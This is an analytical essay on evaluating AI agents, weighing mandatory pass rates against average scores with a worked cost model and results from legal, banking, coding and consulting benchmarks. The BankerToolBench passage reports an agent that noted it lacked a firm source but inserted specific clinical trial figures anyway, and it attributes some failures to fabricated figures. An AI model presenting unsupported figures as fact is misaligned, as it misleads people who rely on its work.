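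## Should the minimum outweigh the average in deployment decisions?

A firm choosing between two agents may find that the one with the higher mandatory pass rate has the lower average score. In the supplier example, agent A's memo is adequate and scores 60%, while agent C's is inadequate and scores 80%. The argument for letting the pass rate decide has four premises:

- Other merits can't make up for an unmet mandatory criterion.
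- The firm can't catch failures cheaply before someone acts on them.
- The list of mandatory criteria covers what adequacy requires.
- The firm is deciding whether to use an agent at all, not which of several adequate agents it prefers.

If all four premises are true, the average adds little, because inadequate outputs do harm, nobody stops them, and the pass rate measures how often this happens. But each premise is true of only some deployments.

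### What eight out of ten risks are worth

Harvey's legal benchmark gives no partial credit. Grupen and colleagues defend this with the example of a report on a company acquisition that identifies eight of ten risks. They write that such a report is "not 80% useful", because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal, force the firm to redo the analysis, or surface after closing. This is convincing if the client assumes the report is complete. The client can't learn about the other two risks from the eight listed, and a long, careful list may even persuade them that there are no more.

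A lawyer who treats the same report as a draft gets more out of it, because the agent has already written up eight risks and the lawyer can concentrate on looking for others. Grupen and colleagues expect firms to work roughly this way, with lawyers delegating tasks and reviewing the results. They also want the benchmark to show where agents can do "all, some, or none" of a task, but under an all-pass rule an agent that does some of the task fails just like one that does none. Bob Ambrogi of LawSites, a blog on legal technology, points out that Harvey sells legal AI and that its own team chose what counts as good legal work. A firm that reviews every draft may reasonably choose a different standard.

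Investment bankers' opinions support both sides. The researchers behind *BankerToolBench* asked them how close each output was to something they would send to their boss, and whether they would work from it or start from scratch. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives the results from an earlier version of the paper:

| Bankers' rating of the output | Share of ratings |
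|---|---|
| Sendable as it is | 0% |
| Needs light edits | 13% |
| Needs moderate edits | 19% |
| Needs major rework | 41% |
| Unusable | 27% |

An output can be a useful starting point and still be too risky to send unchanged. The bankers said they would work from the output in 69% of cases, but only 32% of the ratings were for work that needed moderate edits or less. So in at least 37% of cases, a banker would build on something that needed major rework or was unusable as it stood. In 55% of cases, they put the chance of a bad outcome above 99% if they sent the output unchanged.

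The bankers were predicting what they would do, and the researchers didn't measure whether it would save time. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has rough estimates for code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 changes to two large open-source projects, and METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results by hand. None was ready to be merged into the project. The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours to write theirs. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed the developers' tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. Even a draft that failed the tests might therefore save about half an hour.

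But METR's staff made these estimates by comparing each draft with the developer's finished solution, so they could see what was missing. A lawyer looking for two more risks has no such reference and may have to read every contract again, in which case the draft saves only writing time.

The answer also depends on what is wrong with the draft. In one BankerToolBench task, an agent had to build a spreadsheet model of a merger that showed the effect of paying in cash, shares or a mix. It did the calculations in separate code and pasted the results in as fixed numbers, so nothing updates when a banker changes the purchase price, and someone has to rebuild the model. The researchers argue that outputs in high-skill work "fail all at once". That fairly describes this spreadsheet, but not a memo that needs one more sentence.

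If someone uses the output as it is, its other merits can't make up for a failure to meet a mandatory criterion. Those merits do have value in a draft, as long as the reviewer can find and fix the faults in less time than it would take to start again.

### Whether anyone catches the failure

Some failures are easy to catch, such as a program that crashes, a laptop that costs more than the budget, or an email with no subject line. Others can't be seen in the output, as when C's memo misses the delivery conflict.

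BankerToolBench describes a more worrying case, in which an agent had to compare several drugs and cite a source for its figures. The agent found no filings for a drug called eblasakimab and noted that it needed a firmer source than its own memory, but it put specific clinical trial results into the slides anyway. A banker in a hurry might not check one figure for a little-known drug. BankerToolBench attributes 13% of the classified GPT-5.4 failures to fabricated or unsupported figures like these.

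Maloo goes further and argues that an analysis of the wrong problem "reads as competent" and passes internal review. The KWBench results show that agents produce such work and that it is polished, but Maloo didn't test whether human reviewers notice the mistake. The bankers' ratings suggest that reviewers often do, at least when asked to look for problems, since the bankers expected most of the outputs to end badly. The ratings can't show how many faults the bankers overlooked.

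### A cost comparison

How much the pass rate should count depends on what failures cost and how many of them a reviewer catches. Suppose an adequate supplier memo is worth 100 to a firm, and meeting all the optional criteria adds another 40. An inadequate memo costs 1,000 if nobody notices, and 50 if a reviewer catches it and someone has to redo the work. The firm can choose between two systems:

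- System X writes an adequate memo 95% of the time, and its adequate memos meet 20% of the optional criteria.
- System Y writes an adequate memo 85% of the time, and its adequate memos meet 90% of the optional criteria.

The average weighted score strongly favors Y. If the inadequate memos all look like C's, X averages 69% and Y averages 94%. The value to the firm is:

**value per memo = p × (100 + 40q) − (1 − p) × F − r**

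Here p is the mandatory pass rate, q is the quality given adequacy, F is the average cost of a failure, and r is the cost of reviewing a memo. Without review, F is 1,000 and r is 0. If the firm pays 10 per memo for a review that catches 95% of failures, F falls to 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 97.5.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the adequate memos | 102.6 | 115.6 |
| Cost of failures without review | −50.0 | −150.0 |
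| **Total without review** | **52.6** | **−34.4** |
| Cost of failures with review | −4.9 | −14.6 |
| Cost of reviewing | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| **Total with review** | **87.7** | **91.0** |

Without review, the firm gains from using X but loses from using Y. With review, Y is slightly better than X.

Y leads only if the reviewer catches at least 92% of failures. If the reviewer catches 90% instead of 95%, X is ahead again, 85 to 84. ShellBench's judge caught only 84% of unmet criteria. If a reviewer caught inadequate memos at that rate, X would be worth about 83 and Y about 76.

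The review also has to cost less than about 48 per memo. Above that, the firm does better to use X without review than Y with it. This limit matters when the reviewer has to reread all the files.

Y compares better with X if the inadequate memos are useful as drafts. If a caught failure saves the firm 30 instead of costing it 50, X is worth about 92 and Y about 102 with the original review.

A percentage point of pass rate is still worth more than a point of polish in both cases. For X, it is worth about 29 points of polish without review and about 5 with it. Y is the better choice with review only because its 70-point lead on polish outweighs its 10-point deficit on pass rate. The amounts are invented, but the choice between these two systems depends only on the average cost of a failure. X is better whenever that cost exceeds 130, which is only a little more than an adequate memo is worth.

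### When the mandatory list is wrong

The calculation assumes that an output that meets every mandatory criterion is adequate. METR's 2025 study of code shows that this assumption can fail badly when the only mandatory criteria are tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests on 38% of its attempts, yet none of the 15 results that METR staff reviewed was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four included too few tests for the new code, three lacked proper documentation, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. The study used two large projects with strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted more.

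METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study with better-qualified judges (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project). The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to grade agents' solutions to real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. METR did not tell them whether a model or a person had written each solution. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

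Some of those refusals were about style, but others were for solutions that broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Even when METR also counted every solution that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' scores were only about half of what the tests had given them, so fussiness over final details is not the main explanation.

The study is a limited guide to current agents. Its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR expects that better instructions or a round of feedback would fix many of the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also recommends a different benchmark because this one is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on its tasks or solutions.

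A pass rate based on an incomplete list of requirements is too high. An average of the same tests has the same gap, so this isn't a reason to prefer the average. Optional criteria might help a little if agents that take care over extras also make fewer unlisted mistakes. In BankerToolBench, a high weighted score predicted bankers' approval almost as well as a second banker did. But KWBench's failed outputs also met many optional criteria, so meeting them is a weak safeguard. The better remedy is to add the missing requirements to the list.

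*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark in which a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a "blocker". Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks and chose as blockers the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it. Besides correctness, these can include speed or leaving unrelated files alone.

A list like this can also demand too much. In one task, an agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text, but the solution fails a blocker. Lu and colleagues defend the blocker, arguing that a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. That risk matters for software that people will maintain for years, but not for a script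 someone needs this week. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* finds a similar problem with tests from real pull requests, which can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution.

Before relying on a list of criteria, a firm can test it as FrontierCode's task writers did. Each writer tried to get a deliberately wrong or lazy solution past the criteria, and then checked that a valid but unexpected solution could pass.

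### Whether to use an agent, and which one

Firms often choose among several agents that would all do the job. When the agents' pass rates are too close to tell apart, the quality of their passing work is a better basis for choosing. A natural compromise is to set a required pass rate, drop the agents that fall short, and compare the rest on quality.

This works well unless an agent falls just below the line. If the required rate is 95%, the firm would accept a plain agent at 95.1% and reject a polished one at 94.9%. In the cost example without review, that difference in pass rates is worth about 2 per memo, while a 70-point lead in polish is worth about 27. The firm should therefore treat pass rates that differ by less than the margin of error as equal.

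Another option is to require both a minimum and an average for each output. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) did this in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, which tested three research agents on 70 management-consulting tasks. In one task, an Indian maker of car parts wants to know whether to enter the European market. According to a note in a spreadsheet, the company can only export and can't build a factory there, which changes the right answer from yes to no.

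Each response had to pass a set of yes-or-no checks, about 15 per task. An expert also scored it from 0 to 3 on five qualities: accurate data, sound analysis, relevance, precise execution and usable format. Asthana and colleagues accepted a response if it met three conditions:

- it passed at least 80% of the checks;
- it scored above 0 on every quality;
- its five scores averaged at least 2.5.

Of the 210 responses, 59 passed enough checks. Of those, 42 scored at least 2 on every quality, and 29 also reached the required average. The formal minimum was only a score above 0. It made no difference because all 57 responses with a 0 also failed another condition.

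This rule differs from a plain minimum because it also requires a certain average. That requirement excluded 13 responses that had passed enough checks and scored at least 2 on everything, although Asthana and colleagues treat 2 as the level for adequate work. A response with five 2s fails, and so does one with two 3s and three 2s, because it averages 2.4. These 13 are much like A's memo. A consulting firm that charges for polished advice might be right to reject them, but a manager who just needs a sound answer would lose nearly a third of the 42.

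In other respects, the rule is too lenient. A response can pass despite failing any three of the 15 checks. It can also pass with a score of 1 for accurate data if its other four scores are 3s, because the average is then 2.6. A firm that adopts the rule should raise the minimum to 2 and name the checks that every response must pass. Raising the minimum would not have changed any of the 29 acceptances.

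A strict minimum can leave the average with little influence. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) combine a weighted score with gates to rate how well developers have engineered an agent for reliability and safety. When they applied the scheme to 30 open-source agents, the thresholds determined the levels, not the weights. However, they had no evidence from actual runs, and without it the rules limit an agent to two of the seven possible "stripes". They also haven't yet validated the levels.

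### Setting the required pass rate

No single pass rate is right for every use. An agent is worth using if it does better than whatever the firm would do otherwise, which means:

**p > (F + r + H) / (F + v)**

Here v is the value of an adequate output, including its polish, and H is the net value of the alternative. For system X, v is 108. If the alternative is to have no memo, H is 0, and X needs a pass rate above 90% without review but only about 52% with it. If its pass rate falls between those figures, X is worth using with a reviewer but not alone.

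The usual alternative to an agent is a person. Suppose an analyst writes an adequate memo 97% of the time, meets half of the optional criteria and costs 60 more per memo than the agent. Without review, the analyst's memos are worth about 26 each after that extra cost, and X needs a pass rate of about 93% to beat them. X meets that rate even though it fails more often than the analyst, because it is much cheaper. If the analyst costs only 20 more, X needs about 96% and falls short.

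Comparing agents with people requires the same criteria and reviewers for both. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A firm that required a 95% acceptance rate from an agent on this test would be setting a higher bar than merged human work met. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by the human rate, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

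The 68% is a rough figure because, with 47 solutions, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 55% to 81%. It also partly reflects disagreement among reviewers, since maintainers rated about 85% of the human solutions as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The human developers had usually revised their work after feedback, while the agents had one attempt. The study supports measuring human work before setting a standard, but it doesn't supply a standard that other firms can copy.

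Severity also matters, because a pass rate counts a small shortfall and a disaster as one failure each. In the consulting benchmark, 11 responses from OpenAI's o3 agent were accepted based on experts' scores, compared with 9 each from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no real difference. But o3 scored 0 on at least one quality in 7 of its 70 responses, compared with 29 for Claude and 21 for Gemini. A 0 means that something was absent or seriously flawed, such as fabricated data. Asthana and colleagues consider acceptance the relevant measure of whether an agent is ready for production. For a firm with little time for review, the number of zeros may be just as relevant.

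The cost example shows how large this effect can be. If Y's failures cost only 100 each while X's still cost 1,000, Y is worth about 101 without review and X about 53, although Y fails three times as often. A firm can account for this by setting separate limits for different kinds of failure. It might tolerate a wrong delivery date in one memo out of 50, but a recommendation that would break the budget in only one out of 500.

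Strict limits take many tests to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, an evaluator needs to see it succeed on 59 tasks in a row. For a 1% limit, it takes 299. If X passes 95 out of 100 test tasks, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, and the lower end is below the 90% it needs to work without review. When failures are expensive, the firm should compare the lower end with the required rate and test the agent on tasks like its own. It can start by reviewing every output and use the findings to decide whether the agent can work with less supervision.

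### When the minimum should come first

The mandatory pass rate should dominate the decision when people will act on the output without checking it, or when a proper check takes almost as long as doing the work. It should also dominate when the harm from an unnoticed failure is several times the value of an adequate output. In the fund memo described at the beginning, clear writing can't make up for a wrong figure, because a client may rely on that figure and finding the mistake means going back through the price files.

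The pass rate deserves less weight when reviewers can reliably find faults with little effort and build on the draft. A developer who asks for a first version of a small program, runs it and corrects its faults may prefer system Y. Quality should also decide between agents that all clear the required rate by a safe margin. If the mandatory list fails good work or passes bad work, the firm needs to fix the list before giving the pass rate much weight.

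The average weighted score is the wrong way to measure polish, even where polish matters. A firm choosing between adequate agents needs to know how good their adequate work is, and a firm that wants drafts needs to know how long they take to fix. Neither the average nor a gated score shows either of these. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts the benchmark's gated score but not the pass rate that Cognition, the benchmark's developer, also reports. Anyone deciding whether to let one of the agents in that chart change code unsupervised should look up the pass rate first.
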